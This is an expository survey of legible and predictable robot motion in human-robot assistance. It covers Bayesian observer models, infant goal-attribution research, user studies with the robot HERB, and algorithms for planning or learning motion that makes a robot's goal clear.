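# Legible and communicative robot behavior in human-robot assistance

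## The robot assistant and the person watching it

Robot behavior is legible when a person watching can quickly and confidently work out what the robot is trying to do. Legibility is a topic in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies machines working for or alongside people. It matters a good deal in assistance, where a robot arm may help someone with a motor impairment to eat, or a household robot may clear a table with its owner. Most robots produce functional motion, which is planned to reach the goal without hitting anything and takes no account of who is watching. This suits a robot working alone, as Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) pointed out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, but a person working with a robot interprets its movements as they happen.

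*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a person using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a tissue that is near a cup on a cluttered table. The arm runs under shared autonomy, which combines the person's commands with help from a robot that infers their goal. The robot has inferred from the joystick movements, with high confidence, that the person wants the tissue, and it starts to help by moving the arm along the shortest path. But that path begins almost exactly like the shortest path to the cup. The person sees the arm moving in roughly the right direction but cannot tell which object it is heading for, so they do not know whether to let go of the joystick.

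If the robot has guessed correctly, the person keeps steering anyway, because nothing in the motion shows that they could stop. For a user with a motor impairment, this is the effort the arm is meant to save. If the robot has picked the cup by mistake, the person can't see the error until the two paths diverge, and by then undoing it takes a large correction. Liu and colleagues propose that the arm give up a little efficiency and move early in a way that singles out one object.

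### What the robot may need to convey

Under shared autonomy, the arm in this scene works toward the user's goal, not one of its own. The user doesn't know the robot belief, meaning the probabilities the robot assigns to the goals the user might have. If the user learns what the robot takes their goal to be, they can correct it, and nobody else can because only the user knows the actual goal. If the arm were instead clearing the table by itself while someone sat nearby, it would be useful to convey the robot's own goal, so that the person could adapt by keeping a hand out of the way or reaching for something else.

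A robot can have the same best guess with different levels of confidence. If it gives the tissue a 55 percent probability, the user should keep hold of the joystick, but at 95 percent the user can probably let go. Liu and colleagues use the direction of the arm's movement to convey the inferred goal, and the share of control the robot takes over to convey its confidence.

A robot may also need to show that it is unable to do something. The tissue may be beyond the arm's reach, or the gripper may be unable to hold it, and a person who does not know this will wait or keep pushing. Motion can convey inability even when nobody designed it to. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a study of expressive movement in a lamp-like robot, a version that made only functional movements stretched towards a note before displaying a failure message, and one participant thought it was struggling.

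Finally, the person may want to know why the robot moves as it does. Suppose the arm takes a detour around a glass that the user cannot see from the wheelchair. Even a user who knows that the arm is reaching for the tissue will not know the reason for the detour, and may well take over a movement that was sensible.

A single movement can suggest several of these messages. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, note that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. They also mention an assistive arm that works correctly but leaves the person unsure whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. When motion cannot make the robot's intention clear, they recommend that the robot yield or ask.

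### How people read goals into motion

Whether motion can carry any of these messages depends on how people interpret it. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, argue that people can hardly help seeing actions as means to ends, and that they draw inferences in two directions, from action to goal and from goal to action. An observer who sees a friend busy in the kitchen and thinks they are making coffee expects a cup of coffee. Having assumed that goal, the observer also expects the friend to fetch water and heat it. In practice, people alternate between the two inferences. If the friend reaches for the tea bags, the observer changes the supposed goal to tea, or says that they don't like tea.

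Neither inference has a unique answer. The friend could make coffee in countless ways, even by first planting a coffee bush in the garden. Observers dismiss such possibilities at once, so they must rely on some further assumption. Csibra and Gergely favor the principle of rational action. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote address to roboticists, Gergely states the principle in two parts: actions serve to bring about goals, and an agent reaches its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. An observer who applies the principle can infer any one of the action, the goal, and the obstacles from the other two.

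The classic evidence comes from infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. They then removed the obstacle and showed two test events. In one, the small circle jumped as before. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times, and the straight path did not revive their interest. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that an event violated an expectation. A control group had first watched the same jump with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked equally long at both test events, apparently because a circle that jumps for no reason gave them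 no basis for predicting what it would do next.

Infants also fill in missing reasons. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) recounts a later experiment in which Csibra and colleagues used a screen to hide the spot that the agent jumped over. Twelve-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, looked longer when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle. The result hints at a difficulty for robots. If an arm swings wide of the cup to show that it is reaching for the tissue, the person may suppose that something is in the way.

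Infants do seem to expect agents to act efficiently, though the measured effect is modest and publication bias may have inflated it somewhat. Wik pooled 15 papers with 1,020 infants and found a standardized effect of 0.43 for this expectation and no effect in the control conditions, but also found signs of publication bias. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and included expectations about physical objects as well as agents. They found an effect of 0.29, or about two extra seconds of looking, and only one of their two tests detected publication bias. They also examined the old objection that infants merely stare at whatever looks new. Visual novelty had an effect of similar size, but it varied with how thoroughly the infants had got used to the first event, whereas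 the response to unexpected events varied with age, which is hard to explain if both are the same reaction.

Two newer experiments are closer to the situation at the table. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when an agent took an unnecessary detour to its object, with a Bayes factor of about 324 in favor of the predicted difference. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal*, Schingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a choice between two identical outcomes, one of which was easier to reach. Infants of 14 to 16 months looked more towards the easier one, so they seem to compare alternatives by how easy they are to reach, much as the person with the joystick must compare the tissue and the cup.

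These findings would be of little use to roboticists if people interpreted only living things this way. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of children under three. In one, infants of six and a half months identified a humanoid robot's destination and judged whether its path was efficient, but did not attribute a goal to a featureless box. In a reply to that experiment, *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (2008), Gergely Csibra found that a human shape was not necessary, since infants of the same age attributed a goal to a box that varied its detours within the range of efficient paths.

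The transfer has limits. In the studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed, twelve-month-olds followed a robot's gaze but did not expect an object to appear where it looked, although they did expect this with a human. Across six experiments, *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022) found that adults were faster to infer what a human was looking at or about to do than what a robot was. None of this requires the observer to think that the robot has a mind. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* points out that people may treat a robot as if it had mental states simply because doing so predicts its behavior well, and the person at the joystick needs to predict what the robot will do.

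### Goals, costs and probabilities

To plan with this psychology, a robot needs it expressed mathematically. A goal is an end state, such as the gripper closed around the tissue. A trajectory is the whole movement from start to goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot may meet. An arm under joystick control needs a policy because the person can push it off any path planned in advance. The cost function C assigns each trajectory a cost, which is a number that measures effort. C represents what the observer expects the robot to minimize, which may differ from the effort its motors actually use. The usual example is path length.

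A designer can use these pieces to build an observer model, the robot's model of how a person infers its goal, belief or next action from what it does. Before the arm moves, the observer gives each goal a prior probability, which is one half each for the tissue and the cup if nothing favors either. After seeing part of the movement, the observer updates this to a posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of that movement given the goal.

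The remaining question is how probable a movement is, given a goal. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would have to call the slightest wobble impossible, and Dragan and Srinivasa thought it unlikely that real people react that way. They adopted the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which costlier behavior is exponentially less probable but never impossible. For a trajectory ξ,

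P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that in the opening scene the arm has moved part of the way along a shortest path to the tissue. If the goal were the cup, this start would make the whole path 0.1 units longer than necessary. Counting only the shortest way to finish each reach, the tissue gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the cup a weight of exp(−0.1), about 0.90. With equal priors, the posterior for the tissue is 1/1.90, or roughly 52 percent, so the person has learned almost nothing. If the start would instead add a full unit to the cup path, the posterior rises to 73 percent, and with three units it reaches 95 percent. Many versions of the model multiply the cost by a coefficient β. A large β describes someone who expects nearly perfect efficiency, while a β close to zero makes all paths about equally likely.

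Liu and colleagues apply the model to both the person and the robot. A push on the joystick is more probable under a given goal if it makes more progress towards that goal with less effort, and each push updates the robot's belief about the goal. The robot then judges its own movements by the same formula, assuming that the person interprets the arm's movements as the robot interprets the joystick's. This assumption is convenient, but people may expect a different C from the one in the software. Dragan and Srinivasa named finding the C that each observer expects as a key challenge.

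An assistance game models a person and a robot together. Both act, and the robot's task is to serve the person's goal, which only the person knows. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes interaction in general as a two-player game. Dragan argues that a helping robot should treat the person's wishes as unknown, and their actions, corrections and orders as evidence of those wishes. People who know that the robot is learning behave differently from people acting alone, because they have a reason to teach. A push that clearly shows whether they want the tissue or the cup may be more useful than the most direct push. The robot also has a reason to be clear, since a person who can see what it has concluded knows whether to let go or step in. A robot that solved this game well would therefore communicate without being told to, but Dragan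 acknowledges that the group's own work wrote transparency directly into the robot's objective because solving the full game takes more computation.

### Legible, readable, predictable

For years roboticists used several words for these qualities without clearly distinguishing them. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, "predictable" meant expected, and authors rarely explained it. "Legible" was a word for writing, so authors who applied it to motion explained it, usually as meaning that observers could recognize, infer or understand the robot's intentions. Takayama, Dooley and Ju, in *Expressing Thought*, used "readable" to cover both figuring out what a robot is doing and predicting what it will do next. A 2013 definition by Lichtenthäler and Kirsch likewise combined expressing intent and matching expectations in one property.

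This usage rested on the plausible assumption that a robot makes its intentions clear by moving as people expect. Some groups therefore tried to make motion legible by making it more predictable, for example by learning it from human demonstrations. Others made the robot easier to see, or borrowed techniques such as anticipation from animated film.

In 2013 Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability. Legibility concerns inferring the goal from the motion, and predictability concerns inferring the motion from a known goal. Csibra and Gergely had already described these two directions of inference. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read the result, and fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the habitual scrawl, so it is predictable even if it is hard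 to read. The direct reach in the opening scene is similar. An onlooker who knew the arm was going for the tissue would expect that motion, but one who didn't know couldn't tell whether it was going for the cup instead.

Researchers still do not fully agree on the vocabulary. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on explainable robots and found that authors still used terms such as "transparency" and "legibility" in different ways. Pagliarani and colleagues keep the 2013 distinction and group both properties under the term "behavioral intelligibility."

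## Legibility and predictability as two different properties

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) expresses the observer's two inferences, from motion to goal and from goal to motion, as functions. The function I_L takes the part of a trajectory that the observer has seen and returns a goal. The function I_P takes a goal and returns the whole trajectory that the observer imagines. Motion is more legible the less of it the observer must see before I_L returns the right goal. It is more predictable the closer it stays to the trajectory that I_P returns.

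Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, adds consistency as a property between functional and predictable motion. Motion is consistent if similar problems produce similar trajectories. Many planners sample random arm positions until they find a collision-free path, so the same arm may reach for the same cup differently every time. A planner can produce consistent motion by minimizing a cost function, but the motion may still surprise people if they have a different cost function in mind.

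### The observer model

To use these definitions, a robot needs a model of each function. The model for I_P assumes that the observer expects the trajectory with the lowest cost C. Dragan and colleagues score the predictability of a trajectory ξ as exp(−C[ξ]), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost grows.

Dragan's thesis derives this exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the robot knows only the average cost K that the observer expects. Many probability distributions over trajectories have that average, and the principle selects the one that assumes the least beyond it, which is P(ξ) ∝ exp(−λC[ξ]). This is the noisily rational model, with λ in place of β. If K is close to the lowest possible cost, the observer is almost certain that the robot will move efficiently. The thesis then absorbs λ into C, so λ disappears from the formulas.

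For I_L, the model applies Bayes' rule as before. Let S be the start, Q the robot's current position, and S→Q the motion between them, which the observer has watched. For each candidate goal G,

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G).

P(G) is the prior, and P(S→Q | G) is the probability that a trajectory heading for G would begin in this way. To find it, take every trajectory from S to G, weight each by its probability, and work out what share of the total begins with S→Q. If the cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its parts, the share is

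P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C[S→Q]) · ∫exp(−C[Q→G]) / ∫exp(−C[S→G]).

The upper integral runs over all the ways to finish the movement from Q, and the lower one over all the ways to make the whole movement from S.

For an arm with many joints these integrals are expensive to compute. Laplace's method approximates each one by its largest term, which belongs to the cheapest trajectory, multiplied by a constant. Write V_G(Q) for the cost of the cheapest trajectory from Q to G, and V_G(S) for the cost of the cheapest one from S to G. If C is quadratic, the constants are the same for every goal and drop out, which leaves

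P(G | S→Q) ∝ [exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] · P(G).

The numerator is computed from the best reach for G that begins with the motion the observer saw, and the denominator from the best reach for G with any beginning. The fraction is close to 1 if the observed motion is efficient for reaching G, and small if it is very inefficient, even assuming the robot moves perfectly from then on. Dividing each goal's value by the sum over all goals turns the values into probabilities.

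When the observer applies the same C to every goal, the cost so far, C[S→Q], also cancels. The posterior then depends only on the prior and on V_G(S) − V_G(Q), which is how much closer, in cost, the robot has come to each goal. This observer ignores the route the robot took to Q. That is a strong simplification, since a real person would presumably notice if the hand had taken a long detour.

### Two objects and two paths

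Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for the tissue at (2, 10), while the cup is at (−2, 10). C is path length, and each object has a prior of one half. Path length keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is not quadratic, so the formula is only an approximation here. Both objects are equally far from the start, so V_G(S) is √(2² + 10²) = √104 ≈ 10.20 for each.

The straight path to the tissue has its midpoint at (1, 5). An alternative path runs straight to (3, 5), well to the right, and then straight to the tissue.

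| | Straight path, at (1, 5) | Detour, at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance so far, C[S→Q] | √26 ≈ 5.10 | √34 ≈ 5.83 |
| Shortest way on to the tissue | √26 ≈ 5.10 | √26 ≈ 5.10 |
| Shortest way on to the cup | √34 ≈ 5.83 | √50 ≈ 7.07 |
| Weight of the tissue | exp(10.20 − 5.10 − 5.10) = 1 | exp(10.20 − 5.83 − 5.10) ≈ 0.481 |
| Weight of the cup | exp(10.20 − 5.10 − 5.83) ≈ 0.481 | exp(10.20 − 5.83 − 7.07) ≈ 0.067 |
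| Probability of the tissue | 1 / (1 + 0.481) ≈ 0.68 | 0.481 / (0.481 + 0.067) ≈ 0.88 |
| Length of the whole path | 10.20 | 10.93 |

The detour is 7 percent longer and raises the probability of the tissue from 0.68 to 0.88. The observer also learns the likely goal sooner. The hand passes through (1.5, 2.5) on the way to (3, 5), and the probability of the tissue is already 0.68 there, although the hand is only half as far up the table as at the midpoint of the straight path.

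The detour is a worse way to reach for the tissue than the straight path, and it cuts the tissue's weight by about half. An observer who knew the goal would therefore find the detour about half as probable. But the detour is a far worse way to reach for the cup, and it cuts the cup's weight by a factor of about seven. This makes the detour less predictable but more legible, because predictability depends only on the tissue's weight, while legibility depends on that weight relative to the cup's.

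The result also depends on the distances involved. If everything on the table were half as far apart, the same two paths would give only 0.59 and 0.73, because the differences in length would shrink by half. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same effect in their planner, which had to exaggerate more when the goals were nearer to the start or closer to each other.

### When the properties coincide and when they conflict

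In many scenes, the motion people expect also makes the robot's goal clear. If the tissue is the only object on the table, the direct reach is both predictable and legible. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use Bayes' rule to state when this happens. Predictable motion maximizes the likelihood, the probability of the motion given the true goal, while legible motion maximizes the posterior, the probability of the true goal given the motion. The two coincide when efficient motion towards the true goal would be very unlikely under any other goal. Their example is a corridor with a possible destination at each end, where a robot that drives efficiently towards one end cannot be taking an efficient path to the other.

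The condition depends on which goals the observer has in mind. A pedestrian who meets the robot in that corridor mainly wants to know which side it will pass on, as Goyal and colleagues point out. The efficient path to the far end makes the robot's destination perfectly legible but doesn't show which side it will pass on.

Legibility and predictability conflict when much of the efficient path to one goal is also nearly efficient for another, as with the tissue and the cup. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses two adjacent targets as its example. Dragan's thesis concludes that a robot should choose between the two properties according to the context, and that planning for predictability does not reliably make the robot's intentions clear. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend making a robot's motion more predictable as uncertainty grows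 and adding cues to clarify what it will do next.

Exaggeration does not help in some ambiguous scenes. Suppose the goal is a glass at (0, 10), between the cup and the tissue, and all three objects have equal priors. Halfway along the straight path, at (0, 5), the glass has a probability of 0.38, barely above its prior of one third. If the hand swings out to (3, 5), the probability of the glass drops to 0.26 and that of the tissue rises to 0.65. Swinging to the left favors the cup in the same way. The most legible path to the glass is therefore the straight one, which is also the most predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this case for the middle of several goals and conclude that scene complexity limits how legible any motion can be.

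Legible motion can look like cautious motion because both may stay far from the wrong object. To separate the two, Dragan and Srinivasa placed an obstacle that was not a possible goal beside the path. Their planner moved the hand closer to this obstacle than an observer would expect, because moving in that direction distinguished the true goal from the other possible goal.

### The online study

These predictions come from the model, so Dragan and colleagues also tested whether people found one motion more predictable and another more legible for the same task. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded those who failed an attention question, such as naming the color of the robot.

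Participants watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a point robot shown as a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human. The researchers designed two trajectories by hand for each character, so that one scored higher on predictability and the other on legibility. For HERB, the predictable trajectory scored 0.54 on predictability and the legible one scored 0.42. Their legibility scores were closer, at 0.63 for the predictable trajectory and 0.67 for the legible one.

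The researchers tried to ensure that only the path of the hand differed. They gave HERB the same timing, elbow position and finger movements in both videos, and rotated its wrist as people do in natural reaching. They cropped out the human's head so gaze could not reveal the target. They also slowed the videos down.

Different participants judged predictability and legibility. Three groups, one per character, judged predictability. They saw the character at the start, learned its goal, and drew the path they imagined it would take. They then watched both videos, in an order that varied between participants, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. Six groups, one for each combination of character and trajectory, judged legibility. They did not know the goal beforehand and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

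Overall, the results matched the model's predictions. Participants rated the predictable trajectories 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible ones (p < 0.001). On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible trajectories averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p = 0.019), while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were small. In each case, the choice of trajectory accounted for about 2% of the variation in responses (η² = 0.02).

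The advantage in legibility was clear for the point robot and HERB but weaker for the human. People who watched the human's exaggerated reach were mostly right about the target but took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that observers have firm expectations of human movement and lose confidence when a person departs from them even slightly.

The predictability ratings differed by character, and the reported result for the human appears to contain an error. Dragan and Srinivasa state that the predictable path was the more expected one for both the point robot (p < 0.001) and the human, but they give an adjusted p of 0.28 for the human, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Dragan's thesis repeats both the conclusion and the number. The intended value may have been 0.028, because a zero seems to be missing elsewhere in the journal article too. There,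 a difference described as significant is reported with p = 0.45, although the test statistic implies a value of about 0.02. Without a correction, the human result is best left out of the case for the hypothesis.

### HERB and the path nobody expected

Participants expected HERB's supposedly predictable path no more than the legible one, and may have expected it less. Their drawings may explain why. For the point robot and the human, they drew roughly straight lines to the target, but for HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew paths that looked more like the legible trajectory.

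The researchers asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would move, and each described a different motion or gave a different reason for it. Two expected the hand to come in from the right, away from the other object. One thought the hand was too big and would knock the object over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB moved one joint at a time and would follow two straight segments. Another expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last thought it would push against the other object for support. The software's cost function, which favors a direct reach at constant speed, matched only some people's idea of how such a machine works.

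A little experience with the robot may narrow these differences. In another online test, described in Dragan's thesis, 16 people first watched HERB make a predictable reach to a target in a different position. They then compared the two original videos, and 70 percent chose the predictable path as closer to their expectation, with a reported p of 0.0251. That value does not fit 16 answers, because 11 out of 16 would give a p of about 0.1. Since 22 out of 32 would give the reported value, the test may have counted two answers per person. The result is at best encouraging evidence that experience narrows the differences.

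HERB's legible path was easier to interpret and no less expected, so legibility and predictability did not conflict on the one real robot in the study. The firm evidence that they can conflict comes from a dot on a screen. This evidence is enough to support the hypothesis as the researchers worded it, which required only that some pair of trajectories show the conflict, but it does not show how often people will notice the conflict in practice.

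### A contrary result and another meaning of "predictable"

Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, in *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability* (2014), looked for a conflict between legibility and predictability in robot navigation and did not find one. They showed 16 people simulated videos of a robot and a person whose paths crossed in an office. The robot could be heading for any of three tables, and the videos covered four navigation methods. Each video paused just before the crossing, and participants said which table the robot was aiming at and how it would change direction. The method with the most correct answers about the table (83 percent) also had the most about the direction (69 percent), and another method had the fewest on both (67 and 44 percent). Across all answers, correctness on the two questions had a weak positive correlation (r = 0.16).

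Lichtenthäler and Kirsch called their experiment a pilot study and suggested that the disagreement arose because they had compared ordinary navigation methods, none of which was designed to maximize one property at the expense of the other. Their questions also differed from those in the 2013 study. Participants had to predict the robot's direction without knowing its destination, so guessing the right table made it easier to predict the direction. That would produce a positive correlation even if the two properties, as Dragan and colleagues define them, were in conflict. The results also bear on design, because people who predicted the direction correctly tended to rate the robot as safer, more comfortable and more reliable, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.28. Correct guesses about the table were not associated with these ratings.

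Neither 2013 definition covers predicting what comes next from what has already happened. Researchers in automated planning, where behavior is a sequence of discrete actions, often reserve the word "predictability" for this task, as *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) does. In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues found the vocabulary just as unsettled in work on plans.

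*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) connects the planning sense with the earlier one through a property called t-predictability. The observer knows the overall goal, such as clearing every object from a table, but not the order in which the robot will do it. The robot chooses the plan whose remaining actions are easiest to guess once the observer has seen the first t actions. With t = 0, the observer sees no actions before guessing, and the best plan is the most efficient one, which is predictability as Dragan and colleagues define it. With t = 1, the most efficient plan may be a poor choice, because several equally good continuations can follow its first action. A robot can do better by starting with an action that leaves only one sensible continuation. With t = 2, its first action may even look irrational until the second makes the rest of the plan clear.

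## Algorithms that produce legible motion and legible policies

An observer model can score an existing path, such as the two reaches researchers designed by hand for HERB. To move legibly in a new scene, a robot has to find a high-scoring path on its own. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) proposed starting from an ordinary path and improving it in small steps. Other groups have since trained robots on people's reactions or on demonstrations, or extended legibility from continuous paths to sequences of separate decisions.

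### Improving a path step by step

The method needs a number to improve. Dragan and Srinivasa take the probability that the observer gives the true goal G* and average it over the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and the probability is the posterior from the observer model. The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. With f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration, the weight falls steadily from T to zero. They set C to half the squared speed added up over the movement, which is lowest for a straight reach at constant speed.

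The planner then follows four steps:

1. Start from the cheapest path to the goal, which is also the most predictable one, and store it as a row of waypoints.
2. At each waypoint, compute the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which a small shift raises the score fastest.
3. Shift the path a little in that direction.
4. Return to step 2 with the new path.

The shift in step 3 is

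ξᵢ₊₁ = ξᵢ + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility[ξᵢ].

A larger η gives smaller steps. The matrix M, which comes from the second derivatives of C, keeps the path smooth by spreading a change at one waypoint to the others, in amounts that fall off linearly towards the two ends.

The gradient explains the shape of the result. With equal priors, the push on the waypoint at time t is proportional to

f(t) · p(G*) · Σ p(G) (∇V_G − ∇V_G*),

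where p(G) is the posterior of goal G at that point, V_G is the cost of the cheapest way on to G, and the sum runs over all the goals. The push moves the waypoint to where the other goals are harder to reach relative to the true one. A rival goal has more influence on the push if the observer finds it more probable.

For the earlier example, with the tissue at (2, 10) and the cup at (−2, 10), let p be the probability that the tissue is the goal. The push becomes f(t) · p(1 − p) · (∇V_cup − ∇V_tissue). Under the squared-speed cost, V_G grows with the square of the distance to G, so the difference in gradients points from the cup towards the tissue wherever the hand is. The push is therefore to the right at every waypoint, and the path bulges away from the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program this exaggeration, which an animator would recognize as one of the twelve classical principles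 of animation.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the observer is undecided and shrinks as p approaches 1. Together with f(t), it concentrates the pushes early in the movement, when they help the observer most. Changing f(t) shifts the bulge earlier or later.

The same formula shows why the planner exaggerates more when the objects are closer together. Each push starts weaker, because the bracket shrinks with the distance between the objects. But the observer also stays undecided for longer, so the pushes fade more slowly as the path bends. For a glass midway between the cup and the tissue, the leftward and rightward pushes cancel, and the path stays straight.

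The cost function C accounts for obstacles, because an observer expects the robot to keep clear of them. In their obstacle scene, Dragan and Srinivasa used a C with a penalty for coming too close, borrowed from the motion planner CHOMP. Their planner still steered the hand towards the obstacle. The posterior ignores the cost of the motion so far, so skimming past an obstacle barely reduces legibility, and a safety margin has to come from a separate constraint.

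Obstacles also make the planner more likely to miss the most legible path. Gradient ascent compares a path only with its close neighbors, so it can stop at a local optimum, a path that is more legible than its neighbors but less legible than one farther away. With obstacles in C, Dragan and Srinivasa often got different results from different starting paths. Even without obstacles, the posterior under their cost is a ratio of sums of bell curves, which can have several peaks. Starting from the most predictable path is convenient but does not guarantee the most legible result.

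In the scene with two objects, the push never quite reaches zero, so the path bulges further with every pass of the loop. Dragan and Srinivasa prevent this with a trust region, which limits how far legible motion may depart from expected motion.

A robot working close to a person must do more than make its goal clear. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines legibility with four other costs in a weighted sum: distance from the person, visibility of the gripper, smoothness, and closeness to the ordinary path. The system, CoMOTO, observes a person for one second, predicts the rest of the person's movement, and minimizes the sum with a standard optimizer. Some of the costs conflict, because the distance cost pushes the arm away from the person while the visibility cost draws it closer.

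In simulation tests against four alternatives, CoMOTO had the best legibility score when the person stood still or reached for a distant object. One alternative optimized only legibility, using the same formula, so it should have scored best, but it may have stopped at a local optimum.

### Learning from people's reactions

All of these planners need someone to write down C. Nguyen, Chiu and colleagues (2024) also list slow computation and laborious tuning among the weaknesses of earlier planning methods. A robot doesn't need C if it learns from how quickly people understand its behavior.

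In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), thirty people shared a task with a humanoid robot. The robot reached for a button and pressed it, and the person had to press a button of the same color as soon as they felt confident which one the robot was going for. The robot's reward depended on how quickly and successfully the two finished. Grizou explains in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* that this indirectly rewards legibility, because a person who recognizes the target sooner can start moving sooner. The learning method tried random variations of the robot's movement and shifted towards the ones that earned more reward.

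The robot's movements became more legible even though the reward measured only the task, which is good evidence that legibility helps a shared task. Movements that the robot had learned with one person were also more legible to others, which suggests that it had not merely adapted to one partner's habits. How well the movements worked for everyone depended on how the software represented them. However, every trial takes up a person's time, and the robot has to make many unclear movements before it finds a clear one.

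*Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories* (Bied and Chetouani, 2020) explores how to add an observer's feedback to the signals a robot learns from. *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the human observer with a neural network. One network generates the motion, a second predicts how it will continue, and an evaluator converts the motion into a reward for legibility. This training needs no data from real people, but any error in how the predictor models people carries over into the robot's behavior.

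Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to find the missing C. It looks for the reward or cost under which some recorded behavior would be optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behavior under a given reward. In a master's thesis at Delft, Hoogerwerf (2018) applied the closely related method of inverse optimal control to people's point-to-point movements, recorded with two depth cameras. An inner loop computes the best movement for a given set of weights on several physical costs. An outer loop compares that movement with the recorded one and searches for better weights.

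Hoogerwerf hoped that more human-like motion would be both more legible and more predictable. A planner using a cost function that reproduces human reaches would produce the motion people might expect, but that motion can still leave the goal unclear, as the direct reach for the tissue does. The recovered cost function would be more useful as the C in a legibility optimizer. Even there, the function would describe how people move, and the five people who imagined HERB's reach did not all expect the robot to move like a person.

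### Diffusion models that imitate the clearest demonstrations

More recent methods learn from recorded demonstrations with diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, random noise is added to recorded movements, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new movement, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. If the network also receives a goal as input, it generates movements towards that goal. *Legible Robot Motion from Conditional Generative Models* (Bronars and Xu, 2023) reported that its generative approach produced motion 76 percent more legible than standard models that receive a goal.

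Bronars, Cheng and Xu developed the idea further in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024). They trained a network on demonstrations that people recorded by remote control, with several ways of reaching each goal. The demonstrations need no legibility labels. The network learns to predict a short sequence of actions from recent states and the goal. In a random share of the training examples, they blanked out the goal so that the network also learns how the robot moves in general.

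The legibility comes in when the robot moves. At every step of noise removal, the network makes three estimates of the noise: for the true goal g*, for an opposing goal g⁻ that the observer might suspect, and for no goal at all (∅). The software combines them as

ε = (1 + w) ε(g*) − αw ε(g⁻) − (1 − α)w ε(∅).

The printed equation also has g* in the second term, but the accompanying text makes clear that g⁻ is meant. The weight w sets the strength of the guidance, and α sets how much of it goes towards avoiding the opposing goal. The best results came with α close to 1. In effect, the robot favors actions that are typical of reaching for the tissue and untypical of reaching for the cup. This preference is close to what the posterior measures, but it depends only on the most recent stretch of motion.

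A large w also pushed the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, and the robot often failed to recover. Bronars and colleagues therefore start with strong guidance and reduce it by multiplying w by a factor γ after each batch of actions, so the robot's motion is expressive at first and then directed mainly at reaching the goal. For the simulated reach, they used w = 7.5 and γ = 0.5.

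In that simulated task, an arm trained on 200 demonstrations reached for one of two adjacent blocks. The researchers scaled legibility so that the least legible demonstration scored 0 and the most legible scored 1. Legibility Diffuser averaged 1.14, compared with 0.77 for the same diffusion model without guidance and 0.45 for the demonstrations. On a real arm trained on 100 demonstrations, the scores were 0.68 with guidance and 0.42 without. Guidance did not reduce the success rate in either setting.

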